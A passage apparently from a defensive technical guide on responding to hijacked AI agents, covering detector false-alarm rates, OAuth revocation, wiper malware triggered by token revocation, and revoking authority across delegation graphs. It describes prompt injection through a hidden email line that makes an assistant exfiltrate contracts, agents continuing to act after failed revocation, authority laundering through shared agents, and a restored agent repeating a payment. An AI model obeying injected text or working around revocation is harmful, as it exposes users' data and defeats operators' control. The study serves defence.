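| 1% | 30 | 7.5 hours | 15 minutes |
| 3.8% | 114 | 28.5 hours | 15 minutes |

The last row uses AlignmentCheck's rate with Sonnet 5.5 on AgentDojo. Abbasi and colleagues scored finished sessions, so a live system might do better or worse. If hijacks happened once a month instead of once a day, a 1% rate would mean about 900 wrongful suspensions for the same 15 minutes.

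A minute of exposure can do more harm than a minute of lost work, though. A late inbox summary does little harm, but nobody can get back 14 stolen contracts. Automatic suspension is probably worthwhile for the office assistant at 0.1%, and arguably at 1%. At 3.8%, employees would soon demand an end to the suspensions.

Leaving the decision to people doesn't avoid the problem of false alarms either. At a false-alarm rate of 3.8%, review would take more than 28 hours of work a day, enough to occupy four people full-time. With fewer reviewers, the real hijack would wait in a queue with 114 false alarms, and the delay would grow well beyond 15 minutes.

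A narrower automatic response would have the gateway block only messages to outside addresses and leave the rest of the assistant running until a person has reviewed the alert. The contracts would still stay inside the company, and employees who weren't sending anything outside it wouldn't notice a false alarm. People could then decide whether to take slower or more disruptive steps, such as disabling all 300 copies.

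Valente and Zalewski expect software to make all but a tiny percentage of decisions to restrict access, with a person making the rest. Microsoft claims that its risk-based blocking leaves legitimate agents unaffected. An operator should test that claim on its own agents before relying on it, given the false-alarm rates that Abbasi and colleagues measured and the legitimate agent that took Ghifiardi's bait.

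### Attackers who want the agent shut down

Automatic revocation gives an attacker another way to disrupt a company. An email that persuades an assistant to use a canary will get that assistant suspended, even if the attacker steals nothing. If the same email goes to every employee and the gateway disables all copies after ten alerts, the attacker has shut down the whole service. An attacker may also target the check. *From Shield to Target* (2026) shows this for language models that approve each action before an agent takes it.

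Forged alerts are the easier part of the problem. Ghifiardi's gateway accepted only signed alerts from a verified sensor, and it rejected duplicates and any alert more than 30 seconds old. However, it identified clients by network address, so suspending one could also cut off others that shared the address. If each agent has its own key, a gateway can suspend one without affecting the others.

Signatures don't help when an attacker provokes a genuine alert. Suspending single copies briefly limits the disruption, and a person should approve any step that affects every copy. If many copies raise the same alert within minutes, the operator should look for a message they have all read. Removing that message from every inbox may stop the attack while the copies keep working.

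### Who decides

A person on duty who has the authority to suspend an instance can do so only if their account has the necessary permissions. Microsoft, for example, limits its reports on risky agents to certain administrator roles and requires a particular role to set a policy that blocks those agents. A company should use a drill to check whether the account of the person on duty has the permissions it needs.

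Disabling every copy affects many more people, so it needs approval from someone more senior, with a named deputy. The company can also agree in advance that certain events, such as confirmed theft of the issuer's signing key, justify a complete shutdown without further discussion. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, includes a matrix for assigning these responsibilities and a sample plan for prompt injection.

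Restoring access needs different rules from removing it. An employee shouldn't be the only person who can restore her assistant's access, because she may be the one misusing it. In Google's design, passing a check lifts some restrictions automatically, but the security team may interview the user and their manager before lifting others.

### What to save before a shutdown

Ending an agent's process can destroy evidence that the gateway's log doesn't contain. AI Investigations (2026), an unsigned playbook, points out that the live conversation and the contents of memory disappear when the process ends. The agent's local files last until somebody deletes them, and the model provider may delete its own records within 30 days.

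The operator should first revoke the agent's credentials and block its network connections, which removes most of the danger without erasing anything. It can then pause the process and copy the conversation, working files, stored memory and queue of pending jobs before shutting it down. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, also recommends keeping the documents the agent had retrieved, which in the email case would include message 203. Revoking first also helps because a copy of the agent's memory may contain its tokens, which should be useless by the time investigators share the copy.

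If the process can't be paused, the operator should stop it anyway and accept the loss of some evidence. The gateway and mail server logs will remain, and a few more minutes of evidence don't justify another few thousand harmful calls.

The team also has to record its own actions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) suggests noting which alert started the response, what the team removed from the agent's working context, and whether the team has blocked the suspect item from reuse. If the assistant had saved the hidden line to long-term memory, it could read the line again after a restart with new credentials, even though the original email was gone.

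## Revoking a credential and checking that it worked

Suppose the operator decides to cut off the hijacked copy of the office assistant. That copy holds an access token for the mail server, another for the shared drive, and a refresh token, and several gateways accept them. No single command is certain to block every token at every gateway, because each revocation method changes a different part of the system.

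### What each method changes

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the basic OAuth request for revoking a token. The program that holds the token sends it to the issuer along with its own login details, and the issuer marks the token as invalid. The standard requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. When an issuer that supports both revokes a refresh token, it should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant. If the operator revokes only an access token, the issuer may leave the refresh token working.

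The standard is mainly for users who log out or uninstall an app, and it isn't presented as a defence against theft. The revocation request must contain the token itself and come from the program that received it, so a security team that knows a token only by its number in a log needs an administrator's function at the issuer instead. The issuer sends the same success code for a token it doesn't recognise as for one it has just revoked, so an operator who pastes in a token with a character missing may believe the real one has been revoked. If the issuer replies that the service is unavailable (code 503), the operator must assume the token still works and try again.

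Revoking a token at the issuer stops the next call if the gateway checks every call with the issuer instead of reusing earlier replies. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) suggests that highly sensitive systems never store replies, although this increases traffic. If 300 assistants each make one call a second, the issuer has to answer 300 lookups a second. Storing each reply for five minutes cuts that to one a second, but a hijacked assistant making five calls a second could make up to 1,500 more calls after its token is revoked.

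For self-checked tokens, the issuer can publish a status list. Each token contains a position in the list, and the issuer revokes the token by changing the entry at that position. The gateway periodically downloads the list and checks tokens against its own copy, as browsers have long done with lists of revoked website certificates. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines a common format, which the IETF had approved and was preparing to publish in November 2026. The issuer can't use the list to revoke a token that it issued without a position.

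The issuer can also notify services of a revocation itself. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how one system sends signed security events to another, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events such as the end of a user's session. The issuer either pushes each event to the services that need it or holds it until they collect it. A service that receives an event still has to pass it on to its own gateways.

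*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes an emergency request in which a security tool or a company's login system names a user, without needing a copy of any token. The issuer must then revoke all the user's refresh tokens and make the user sign in again. It should also revoke access tokens if it can. However, the request would log employee 4417 out of all her devices and cut off other agents acting for her at that issuer, which is a lot of disruption if only her email assistant is at fault.

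The issuer's success reply to this request means only that revocation has begun. The issuer may later send a CAEP event to confirm that revocation has finished, but it doesn't have to. Parecki's draft expired in August 2026 and had no formal standing at the IETF, so operators can't assume that the services they use support it.

| Method | Delay before calls stop | Connection needed | What can survive |
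|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking the refresh token | Up to the rest of the access token's lifetime | Operator to issuer | Self-checked access tokens |
| Looking up each token | None, or as long as the gateway stores replies | Gateway to issuer | Static keys and other issuers' tokens |
| Status list | Until the gateway next downloads the list | Gateway to the list, at intervals | Tokens with no position in the list |
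| Security event | Delivery time, if every step works | Issuer to service, then service to gateways | Access at any gateway the event didn't reach |
| Global Token Revocation | Unknown, since the reply confirms only a start | Security tool to issuer | Self-checked access tokens and other issuers' tokens |

An operator can use different methods for different actions. The office assistant's gateway could look up the token before every outgoing email, because nobody can recall a sent email, and use a status list when the assistant reads messages.

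### Credentials that a revocation misses

Even a command that covers a whole organisation can leave working credentials behind. *Revoke OAuth access for your organization*, from the software building and testing service Buildkite, describes a button that administrators can use when they suspect a security incident. It revokes everyone's existing OAuth access and refresh tokens without the administrator having to contact support. The revocation runs in the background, so clicking the button doesn't prove that it has finished.

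The button doesn't affect personal API tokens, browser sessions, OAuth tokens issued without a refresh token, or access to other organisations. It also leaves "agent tokens" working. Buildkite uses "agent" to mean a program that runs build jobs, not an AI system, but an AI coding agent may be able to read one of these tokens from a file.

Suppose a coding agent connects to Buildkite through OAuth and a developer has left a personal API token in its configuration file. The button closes the OAuth connection, but the agent, or a thief who has copied the file, can keep using the API token. Authorisations made after the administrator's confirmation also remain valid, so someone who still controls a logged-in browser might approve a new connection a minute later.

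The command also cuts off the administrator's own OAuth connections, including Buildkite's command-line tool and its remote link for AI agents. An administrator who is using either one to investigate should set up another way in first.

### The order of work

The operator has to combine these methods in an order that doesn't let the agent regain access in between:

1. Isolate the machine or process that runs the agent, so that it can't make further calls or send out secrets.
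2. Tell the issuer to refuse renewals. An agent or thief with a working refresh token could otherwise replace a revoked access token within a second.
3. Revoke the access tokens and end any login sessions.
4. Replace every secret the agent could read, whether or not it was supposed to use it.
5. Try the old credentials at every service and gateway.
6. Readmit the agent, with new credentials, after removing the malicious text from its memory and inputs.

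Isolating a machine doesn't stop a thief from using a token already copied to another machine. The operator should therefore then block renewals and revoke tokens within minutes, without waiting for the investigation to end.

If the assistant has only followed instructions in an email, isolating it just before or just after revoking its tokens makes little difference. If an agent runs code or installs software, the operator generally needs to isolate it before revoking its tokens, because some malware responds to revocation by destroying data.

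### Malware that reacts to revocation

In May 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into more than 170 open-source packages. Infinum, a software company that had to respond, describes the attack in *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*. After stealing a developer's credentials, the code installed a background program that tried the GitHub token every 60 seconds for 24 hours. If GitHub refused the token, the program was set to delete the developer's entire home directory.

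Akamai, a network security company, describes the same mechanism. The mechanism may have failed at first on many machines. The newsletter writer prosperinai reports in *Mini Shai-Hulud* that modern Linux blocked the original delete command, though the security company Wiz then found an updated version. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* reports a similar trap in another attack toolkit.

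The trap reappeared in August, when an attacker took over the account behind two widely used families of JavaScript packages, keyv and cacheable. The malware spread to more than 440 packages. Marinho (2026) writes in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* that this version fetched its command from the attacker, who could change it at any time. Therefore, nobody could know whether revoking the token would delete files, reinstall the malware or do nothing.

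Marinho recommends disconnecting the machine from the network before revoking anything. The program reacts only when GitHub refuses the token, and a disconnected machine receives no refusal. He would then copy the evidence, remove the malware and replace the credentials, in that order. He advises against turning the machine off, because the contents of its memory would be lost.

Disconnection isn't safe against every variant. GitLab (2025) analysed an earlier one that destroyed data if it lost access to both GitHub and npm, the main store of JavaScript packages, at the same time, so disconnecting the machine from the network could have set it off. If the agent runs on a virtual machine, the operator can avoid both triggers by pausing the whole machine with its memory intact, since a paused program can't delete anything. Investigators should then work on a copy. A laptop can't usually be paused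 this way, so its owner has to rely on backups.

Waiting to revoke the token is also risky. The May version stopped checking after 24 hours, but an operator who waited that long would have given the thief a full day with a working token. By Marinho's reasoning, the operator could revoke the token immediately after disconnecting the infected machine, before cleaning it up, as long as it stays disconnected. This would still be dangerous if a second infected machine were online and testing the same token.

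Infinum therefore began by telling all its engineers not to revoke tokens or stop suspicious processes on their own. This was sensible because one engineer acting quickly could have set off the trap. Infinum then scanned every company device centrally and found no infections, so its plan for an infected machine went untested.

### Replacing every secret the agent could read

A register of agents lists the credentials each agent uses. After a compromise, the operator needs a longer list that also includes every credential the agent could have read. For the office assistant, that might include a database password that a colleague once emailed to employee 4417, or a key in a forgotten spreadsheet on the shared drive. Both would still work after the operator revoked the assistant's own tokens.

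If the logs are complete, the operator can replace only the secrets in files and messages the assistant opened. If the logs have gaps, the operator has to assume that the assistant read everything its permissions allowed. This is another drawback of giving an agent access to a whole drive when it needs one folder.

The malware that Marinho describes searched the usual places for credentials and also scanned the disk for anything that looked like a private key or token. He would replace the npm token first, because the malware used it to spread, then the credentials for GitHub, cloud services and build systems, and then any others stored in a file. Laurie (2026) reports in *What the First AI Agent Hack Showed Us About Identity Security* that after an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised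 machines.

Creating a new key doesn't necessarily cancel the old one. Many services let two keys work at once so that customers can switch without interruption, and a thief can use the old key until somebody deletes it. Marinho therefore insists on revoking the old key as well as replacing it. The operator should also create the new secrets on a clean machine and keep them off the compromised one, or the thief may steal them too.

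### Readmitting the agent

To keep the assistant from obeying the same instruction again, the operator has to delete message 203 from the employee's inbox, look for copies in other employees' inboxes and check any files the assistant wrote after reading it.

Searching the assistant's long-term memory for the instruction's exact words can miss it, because the assistant may have paraphrased it, perhaps as a note that contracts should go to files@example.net. Restoring the memory from a backup made before the assistant first read message 203 is safer, even if it loses a few days of useful notes. The audit log shows when the assistant first read the message.

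Coding agents need another check because their settings files can run programs. In the August attack, the infected keyv repository contained settings that started the malware when Claude Code began a session in the folder or when somebody opened it in a common code editor, even if nobody installed anything. Marinho points out that this could infect the computer of an engineer who had downloaded the repository to investigate the attack, or an AI agent that had opened it to inspect it. An operator who restarts a coding agent in the same folder could start the malware again and have to repeat the whole response.

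Marinho recommends rebuilding any machine that definitely ran the malware, since a list of known malicious files may be incomplete. The agent should then return with narrower permissions. The office assistant could run for a few days without permission to send anything outside the company, while someone watches for attempts to do so. Any jobs it had queued before the incident need a separate check first.

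### Testing the old credentials

Before readmitting the agent, the operator should try each old credential from a clean machine. The test should be a harmless request that the credential used to allow, such as listing folder names, because refusal of a request it never allowed wouldn't show that it had been revoked. If a token is tied to a private key, the operator must also sign the request with that key, because the gateway would refuse an unsigned request even if the token were still valid.

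Asking the issuer whether a token is active is quicker than testing the token at every gateway, but it checks only the issuer's record. A gateway that has stored an earlier reply from the issuer may still accept the token. The tester therefore has to wait until the longest storage time has passed, then send a request with the token through every gateway.

A few test calls to a service's ordinary address can easily miss a faulty gateway that still accepts the revoked token. If the service spreads calls at random over eight gateways and one is faulty, each call has a 7 in 8 chance of reaching a gateway that refuses the token. The chance that ten calls all miss the faulty one is (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%.

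### Six stages from the issuer to the effect

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) examines how a revocation can appear to succeed while some gateways still accept the old authority. It divides revocation into six stages.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Recorded | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| Queued | The issuer's system has stored a signed message for delivery |
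| Acknowledged | The receiving service has confirmed that the message arrived |
| Stored | The receiving service has verified the message and saved it |
| Enforced | Every gateway has saved the instruction to refuse calls and returned a receipt |
| Effect prevented | No forbidden change has occurred through any gateway during a stated period |

Their definition of completion can be written as:

complete = recorded by the issuer AND enforced at every gateway AND no forbidden effect through any gateway

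Queuing, acknowledgement and storage don't appear in the formula. They show progress, but evidence that stops at storage can't establish that the revocation is complete. Liu and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases in which the service stores the message. In the first, the service passes the message to all its gateways, which refuse every call. In the second, one gateway never receives the message and lets a forbidden call through.

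Anyone who sees only the first four stages has the same evidence in both cases, so they must give the same verdict. "Complete" would be false in the second case, and any other verdict would fail to confirm the revocation in the first. Confirming that a revocation worked therefore requires either evidence from the gateways and the systems behind them, or a stronger guarantee, such as that gateways refuse calls when they stop receiving updates.

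### The test on 16 machines

Liu and colleagues then built the faulty case on 16 cloud machines. Keycloak, a widely used open-source login server, sent signed revocation messages to two receiving services. Each service was responsible for four gateways, which controlled access to a file store and a database. A test program sent 225 calls through the gateways in rotation, 113 through the first service's gateways and 112 through the second's.

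The researchers created the fault with a firewall rule that stopped the second service from contacting its gateways. Everything else kept working. Both services acknowledged Keycloak's message and saved it, so Keycloak received no sign of the fault. The first service's gateways refused all 113 calls, but the second's allowed all 112, and each of those created a file or a database row. The researchers counted these directly in the file store and database, so the result didn't depend on the gateways' reports.

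The researchers repeated the test 30 times, and then another 30 times on a second set of 16 machines. The fault let exactly 112 calls through every time. The gateways refused all 225 calls without the fault, and did so again after the researchers removed it.

The share of calls that went through was 49.78% because Liu and colleagues chose to cut off four of the eight gateways, and the rotation assigned 112 calls to those four. If they had cut off one gateway, about 28 calls would have gone through, so the share doesn't measure how often revocations fail in practice. The 60 identical repetitions confirm that the fault has this effect, but they aren't independent samples of real systems. How often such a fault occurs is still unknown.

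The gap doesn't seem to come from one piece of software. The researchers replaced their own gateway logic with Open Policy Agent, an independent program for enforcing access rules, and 112 of the 225 calls again went through. They ran that version on a single machine.

### A live agent after a failed revocation

The 225 calls came from a fixed list, but a real agent can react to a refusal, so Liu and colleagues also tested an existing agent built for MCPMark, a benchmark of tasks that use the Model Context Protocol. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, and worked on ten tasks involving files and databases. The researchers revoked its authority after its first tool call finished but before it saw the result.

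| | Revocation reached the gateway | Revocation stored but not passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with later calls | 17 | 18 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

The difference between 31 and 344 calls partly reflects the agent's behaviour, because it usually gave up soon after a refusal and kept working when it met none. The 91% difference is therefore not the share of calls that a working revocation prevents. The more important result is that the gateway refused every later call in one condition and none in the other.

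Some missed revocations caused no harm. Two of the 20 agents with the fault stopped on their own after the first call, and two more kept making calls but changed nothing. The agents also did their work badly, passing the benchmark's own check in only 4 of 60 runs, 20 of which had no revocation. A stronger model might have made more changes, or finished sooner with fewer calls.

### Repairing a missed delivery

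Adding a second way to deliver messages doesn't automatically recover missed ones. In another of Liu and colleagues' tests, one of the services collected its messages from Keycloak instead of waiting for them, and this worked once the service had asked for them. But Keycloak removes a message from its queue after pushing it and receiving an acknowledgement. The service can't collect that message later, even if its gateways never received it.

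Repair therefore has to start when a gateway's receipt is missing, or Keycloak has to keep the message until all the receipts arrive. The researchers compared repair with other approaches by simulating 1,000 gateways while an attacker blocked 20% of direct deliveries. Direct messages, backed by a log that all the gateways could read and by exchanges between gateways, let through an average of 0.9 revoked calls per gateway. Having each gateway check the log at intervals let through an average of about 51 per gateway.

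When the attacker blocked half the deliveries, repair still let through only 1.7 calls per gateway. But it used 9.5 messages per gateway, which the researchers count as a failure because they had set a limit of 8.1 in advance. An operator with a fast internal network might well accept the extra messages. The simulation used simplified models of each approach, so it is a weak basis for choosing between products.

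### Judging whether a revocation is complete

Liu and colleagues also wrote a monitor that applies their definition, and tested it on eight cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. Treating a stored message as proof would have wrongly passed all seven others, and treating gateway receipts as proof would have wrongly passed five. The monitor judged all eight correctly, but the correct answers came from the same definition, so this mostly confirms that the program works as designed.

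An operator without such a monitor can use a checklist:

- **Scope.** There is a written list of every credential, service and gateway involved, and somebody has looked for ones that the register left out.
- **Renewal.** The issuer refuses the old refresh token, and the user's old login sessions have ended.
- **New access.** Nobody has found an unexplained key, account or authorisation that the agent or a thief created before the revocation.
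- **Enforcement.** Every gateway has confirmed that it now refuses the old credential, not merely that it received a message.
- **Tests.** A test call with the old credential failed at each gateway, and so did tests of the other secrets that the operator replaced.
- **Effects.** The mail server, file store and other affected systems show no new changes under the old authority over a stated period.

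The quiet period should last at least as long as the longest remaining lifetime of any access token. If a token has 50 minutes left, ten quiet minutes aren't enough. A quiet period is also weak evidence if the agent was disconnected, because the agent couldn't have made a call, so the checklist needs test calls as well.

If any item is missing, the operator should record the result as unknown. A receipt that arrives late can show that a gateway is now refusing calls, but it doesn't undo a forbidden email sent earlier, so Liu and colleagues' monitor keeps such a violation on record. The monitor also covers only the gateways on its list, so a forgotten gateway could still be accepting calls even when every item is ticked.

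### When a gateway can't check

Sometimes a gateway can't reach the issuer, download a status list or receive events. No protocol can update a gateway that is cut off, so the operator has to decide in advance whether the gateway should refuse calls in the meantime (failing closed) or allow them (failing open).

Refusing calls whenever a status check fails keeps revoked agents out but also stops legitimate ones. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, where a fifth of status checks failed, legitimate users lost 20% of their access under this policy. An attacker who could break the connection to the issuer could stop every agent in the company. If the gateway allows calls when checks fail, an attacker who breaks the same connection can keep using a revoked token while it is down.

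Liu and colleagues don't recommend one policy for all uses, and the right choice does depend on the action:

| Action | Sensible response when the gateway can't check |
|---|---|
| Reading a public web page | Allow |
| Reading the employee's email | Allow for a few minutes on the last known answer, then refuse |
| Sending files outside the company, paying or deleting | Refuse |
| Passing on an alarm from hospital equipment | Allow, and alert a person |

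Under these rules, the office assistant could read mail for part of a ten-minute outage but could not send contracts outside the company at any point during it. The employee might have to wait ten minutes to email a supplier, which is a minor inconvenience. For agents whose work can't wait, the operator can give the gateway a second route to the issuer or let a person approve urgent calls.

The gateway has to distinguish between a reply that a token is inactive and no reply. It should always refuse a call with an inactive token, even if the operator allows that action during outages. Under Richer's standard, the issuer also answers "inactive" when it lacks the information to determine a token's state, so the gateway refuses those calls too. The operator can test the gateway's settings in a drill by disconnecting the gateway from the issuer, then trying one action that is allowed during outages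 and one that isn't.

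## Revoking authority passed to other agents

Even when every gateway refuses the office assistant's old credentials, agents it passed work to may still be running, because sub-agents usually hold their own tokens. In *CAPMAS* (2026), a design for groups of cooperating agents, a coordinating agent copies its token for each sub-agent and adds restrictions to the copy. For example, the project-management agent gets a copy that works only with the projects service, and the personnel agent gets a different one. This limits what each sub-agent can do, but deleting the coordinator's token doesn't delete the copies.

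A sub-agent may also have a token from another issuer, such as a translation company's login system. The operator's issuer can't revoke that token and may have no record of it.

Heartbeat credentials cut off sub-agents when their parent agent stops, but they tie each sub-agent to a single parent. If two people's agents share a sub-agent, the operator first has to work out whether that sub-agent should stop.

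### One shared agent

Suppose agent A drafts contracts for user 1 and agent B checks invoices for user 2. Both use agent C to find documents in the company's archive. The arrows show who has authorised whom:

```
user 1 --> agent A --+
                     +--> agent C
user 2 --> agent B --+
```

User 1 changes jobs, and the operator withdraws her grant to A. A should stop, because nobody else has authorised it. C should take no more work from A but keep working for user 2, whose grant reaches C through B. If the operator instead deletes A and everything below it, C stops too, and B can no longer find the invoices it needs.

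Now suppose user 1 stays, and the operator withdraws A's and B's grants to C. The table compares the correct result of each withdrawal with the result of deleting the whole subtree.

| Grant withdrawn | Who should lose authority | Who stops if the operator deletes the subtree |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 to A | A | A and C |
| A to C | Nobody | C |
| B to C | Nobody | C |
| A to C and B to C together | C | C |

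Withdrawing only one of the two grants to C leaves it authorized through the other, but withdrawing both should stop C. Two people handling the same incident could easily miss this if each checks one withdrawal against the original graph, because each would find no agent to stop and their combined results would also list none. They would get the right answer by working in turn, with the second person checking against a graph that no longer contains the first grant.

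### How VERA decides who loses authority

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, set five requirements for revocation in graphs like this:

1. The request names the grant to withdraw, such as A's grant to C, instead of a whole credential, agent or subtree.
2. An agent that still has a valid chain of grants keeps working.
3. An agent that has lost every chain stops, even if another organisation runs it.
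4. A gateway can check the result from signed evidence it already holds, without contacting a central service.
5. Withdrawals made together produce one joint result.

VERA, which stands for Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents, calculates that result by comparing two lists:

agents that lose authority = reach(G) − reach(G without R)

G is the graph of grants, and R is the set of grants to withdraw. "Reach" means every agent connected to a user by at least one chain of valid grants. If the operator withdraws both grants to C, the reach changes from A, B and C to A and B, so the difference is C.

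Liu, Yu and Jiang also measured how often adding up the results of single withdrawals gives the wrong result for several withdrawals made together. They tried almost 40,000 sets of two to four withdrawals on 200 random graphs of 80 agents each, and this method missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. They chose only grants to shared agents, where this error can occur, so it would probably be less common in ordinary revocations.

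### What the gateway checks

A gateway needs evidence for the result, because someone trying to disrupt user 2's work could report that A's grant to C has ended and omit the grant from B. VERA uses four kinds of evidence to guard against this and other tampering.

| Evidence | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| A signature on each grant and withdrawal from the operator of the agent that made the grant | Forged grants, and withdrawals by people with no right to make them |
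| A complete list of the grants C has accepted, signed by C's operator | Hiding B's grant to make C look cut off |
| A signed roster of all the agents that had authority beforehand | Leaving an agent out of the result |
| A log of withdrawals with a hash of its history | Substituting an older log in which a grant is still valid |

When the operator withdraws both grants to C, the gateway receives a valid chain for A and another for B. C's signed list contains two grants, and the log shows that both have ended. The roster contains no other agents, so the gateway accepts the result. This check took about 464 milliseconds for a graph of 2,000 agents. The gateway runs it once per revocation, so it doesn't slow down every call.

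### VERA's results and limits

The main test ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Thirteen of the combinations contained a shared agent. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent still had another valid grant, VERA kept the agent working every time, while deleting the subtree always stopped it.

Deleting the subtree gave the correct result in 35.7% of 1,960 single withdrawals. Revoking authority only within the organisation that started the withdrawal was correct in 49.0% of them, and it missed agents in all 880 cases where the effects crossed into another organisation. VERA was correct every time, but its own formula defined the correct answer, so this mostly confirms that the program works. The evidence checks rejected all 500 withdrawals with unauthorised signatures and all 260 proofs that left out a grant.

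The researchers designed these workflows, so the percentages don't show how often companies share agents. Better evidence comes from 47 graphs that Liu, Yu and Jiang extracted from 28 applications by other developers. In 31 of the graphs, at least one component received work from two or more others. This suggests that sharing is common, although program code doesn't show what authority the components pass on.

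VERA's formula treats either grant as enough. If company policy lets C open payroll files only when both users agree, withdrawing one grant should stop C, but the formula would let it continue. VERA also doesn't deliver withdrawals to gateways. A gateway that hasn't received a withdrawal still calculates from the old graph, so it can fail like the gateways that never received Keycloak's message.

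### When to stop the whole subtree

VERA calculates only which agents have permission, so it can leave an unsafe agent running. Suppose a malicious email hijacks A, and A passes the text on to C. VERA leaves C running because B's grant to C is still valid, and C may be following the attacker's instructions with access to user 2's documents. Deleting everything below A stops C immediately. It is also simpler, because the operator only has to trace the agents that received work from A and doesn't need to know about B.

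Deleting a subtree also stops legitimate work, and the amount grows with the number of agents. In one set of randomly generated graphs, deletion wrongly stopped about 6 agents on average in the smallest graphs (100 agents) and up to 80 in the largest (2,000 agents).

The operator should choose the revocation method based on the reason for revoking. If user 1 has changed jobs, selective revocation avoids disrupting user 2. If an attacker may have reached C, the operator should stop the whole subtree, then readmit C for user 2 after checking what C has read. The operator should also check B, which may have received malicious text in C's results and will keep running after the subtree is deleted because it isn't below A.

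### Finishing one user's task with another's authority

Leaving C running creates a further risk. Suppose A asked C to collect 40 contracts for user 1, and C had found 25 when the operator withdrew user 1's grant. C still has a token that it received through B, and that token may open the same archive. If C uses it to fetch the other 15, user 1's task continues despite the revocation, and the archive's log wrongly names user 2 as responsible.

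*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* calls this laundering one user's authority through a shared agent. To prevent it, each job carries a record of every set of grants sufficient to authorise it and the set it is using now. After a grant is withdrawn, C may continue a job only if a set without that grant covers that exact job. The system then makes a new authorization decision, switches the job to the other set in a single step and issues a receipt.

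In the example, user 2 never asked for the contracts, so C has to stop. If user 2 had separately requested the same 40 contracts, C could finish collecting them for user 2. The record can also show that a job needs both users' permission, because a set can contain several grants. VERA's formula can't represent this requirement.

Khan and Syed similarly check each call against one chain of grants and don't assume that an agent may combine permissions from different chains. Otherwise, agent C might read a confidential file with permission from user 1 and email it outside the company with permission from user 2, although neither user had allowed both steps.

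These rules depend on knowing which job a call belongs to. A hijacked C could attach user 2's token to user 1's job, so the program around the model should choose the token based on which agent sent the job.

### Why past grants matter

A list of current permissions doesn't show who granted them, so it isn't enough to decide whether an agent should keep its access after one grant is withdrawn. Suppose agents A, B and C can all read the archive at each of two companies, so the lists are the same. At the first company, A and B have both authorised C, but at the second, only A has. If each operator withdraws A's grant to C, C should keep its access at the first company and lose it at the second.

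*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that a more detailed list isn't enough. Even a complete table of which agents can pass authority to which others, directly or through intermediaries, can be identical in two cases that need opposite decisions after the same withdrawal. The operator therefore has to keep a record of the direct grants, or something equivalent.

Whether C should keep working can also depend on grants that were withdrawn and later restored. Suppose the operator withdraws user 1's grant to A while she is on leave and restores it when she returns. Under one rule, the system stores A's grant to C in the meantime and then reactivates it. Under a stricter rule, the system deletes that grant when A loses its authority, and A has to make it again. If the operator later withdraws B's grant to C, C keeps working under the first rule, but under the stricter one it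 stops unless A has granted it access again. The stricter rule is probably the better default because it prevents old grants from returning unnoticed.

This information takes little space to store. By Choi and colleagues' formula, an exact record for 100 agents and one permission can need about 10,000 bits, little more than a kilobyte. About 100 bits would be enough if nobody could revoke anything.

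Relying on a language model to track the grants is much riskier. The researchers tested models on pairs of cases with the same current permissions but opposite correct decisions, and counted a pair only if the model decided both cases correctly. With the full history of grants, GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right. With a 256-token summary, it got none right because the summaries for the two cases in each pair were identical.

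In another test, the open models Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 kept their own notes as grants changed. Qwen3.6 got 57 of 96 pairs right with its own notes and 94 with an exact record, while Gemma 4 got 61 and 88.

A gateway outside the model can prevent harm from these mistakes. In one run of 128 cases, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions, and a gateway with a trusted record of grants blocked all eight. In a separate run without enforcement, Qwen again attempted eight, and all went through. Choi and colleagues used artificial cases, so the error rates may not carry over to real companies, but the operator clearly should keep the record of grants outside the model.

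### Restricting agents before revocation

VERA acts only after somebody has withdrawn a grant. Agent-ZTA, the model by Khan and Syed, also restricts the agents below a suspect one while all their credentials are still valid. It separates what an agent has received permission to do from what it may do now:

permitted now = granted through this chain AND allowed in the chain's current mode AND allowed given the condition of the agents in the chain

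If a monitor reports that A may have been hijacked, the gateway refuses C's next attempt to change a file for A, although it might still let C read. C's work for B continues because A isn't in that chain. The gateway also refuses the change if policy requires a report on A's condition and the latest one is missing or out of date.

Restrictions can also spread upwards, from an agent to the agents that delegated work to it. If C reads a malicious document while working for A, the system can put that chain of delegation into "jail" mode, in which C might be able to read approved diagnostic files but not change anything or pass work to other agents. The system also re-evaluates any of A's actions that depend on C's results, but A's unrelated tasks continue.

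In this example, C can also continue its work for B, but this is safe only if C keeps the two jobs separate. If one running copy of C handles both jobs and they share memory, the malicious document can influence B's job too. The operator could run a separate copy of C for each chain, or mark C itself as compromised and set a policy that restricts all its calls.

The paper gives five security properties with short arguments, and a table of six worked decisions, such as refusing a change when A's report is missing. These follow from the model's rules. The paper has no experiments to show how quickly a real system would restrict C, how much legitimate work it would interrupt, or whether it would outperform a well-configured existing system.

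### Copied, replaced and restored agents

Operators also copy agents to handle more work, replace them with new versions and restore them from backups. Any of these can bring back authority that was already revoked or used up.

*ACRFence* (2026) tested this by saving a coding agent's state just before it made a payment and later restoring that state. The agent paid again in all 10 trials, but made no duplicate payments in 10 trials without a restore. An employee could also rewind an agent to the moment after a manager's approval, then direct it to do something the manager hadn't approved. The paper's rule is that used-up credentials must stay used up after a restore. An operator who restores the office assistant's memory to remove a malicious message should therefore make sure the backup doesn't also restore old approvals and tokens.

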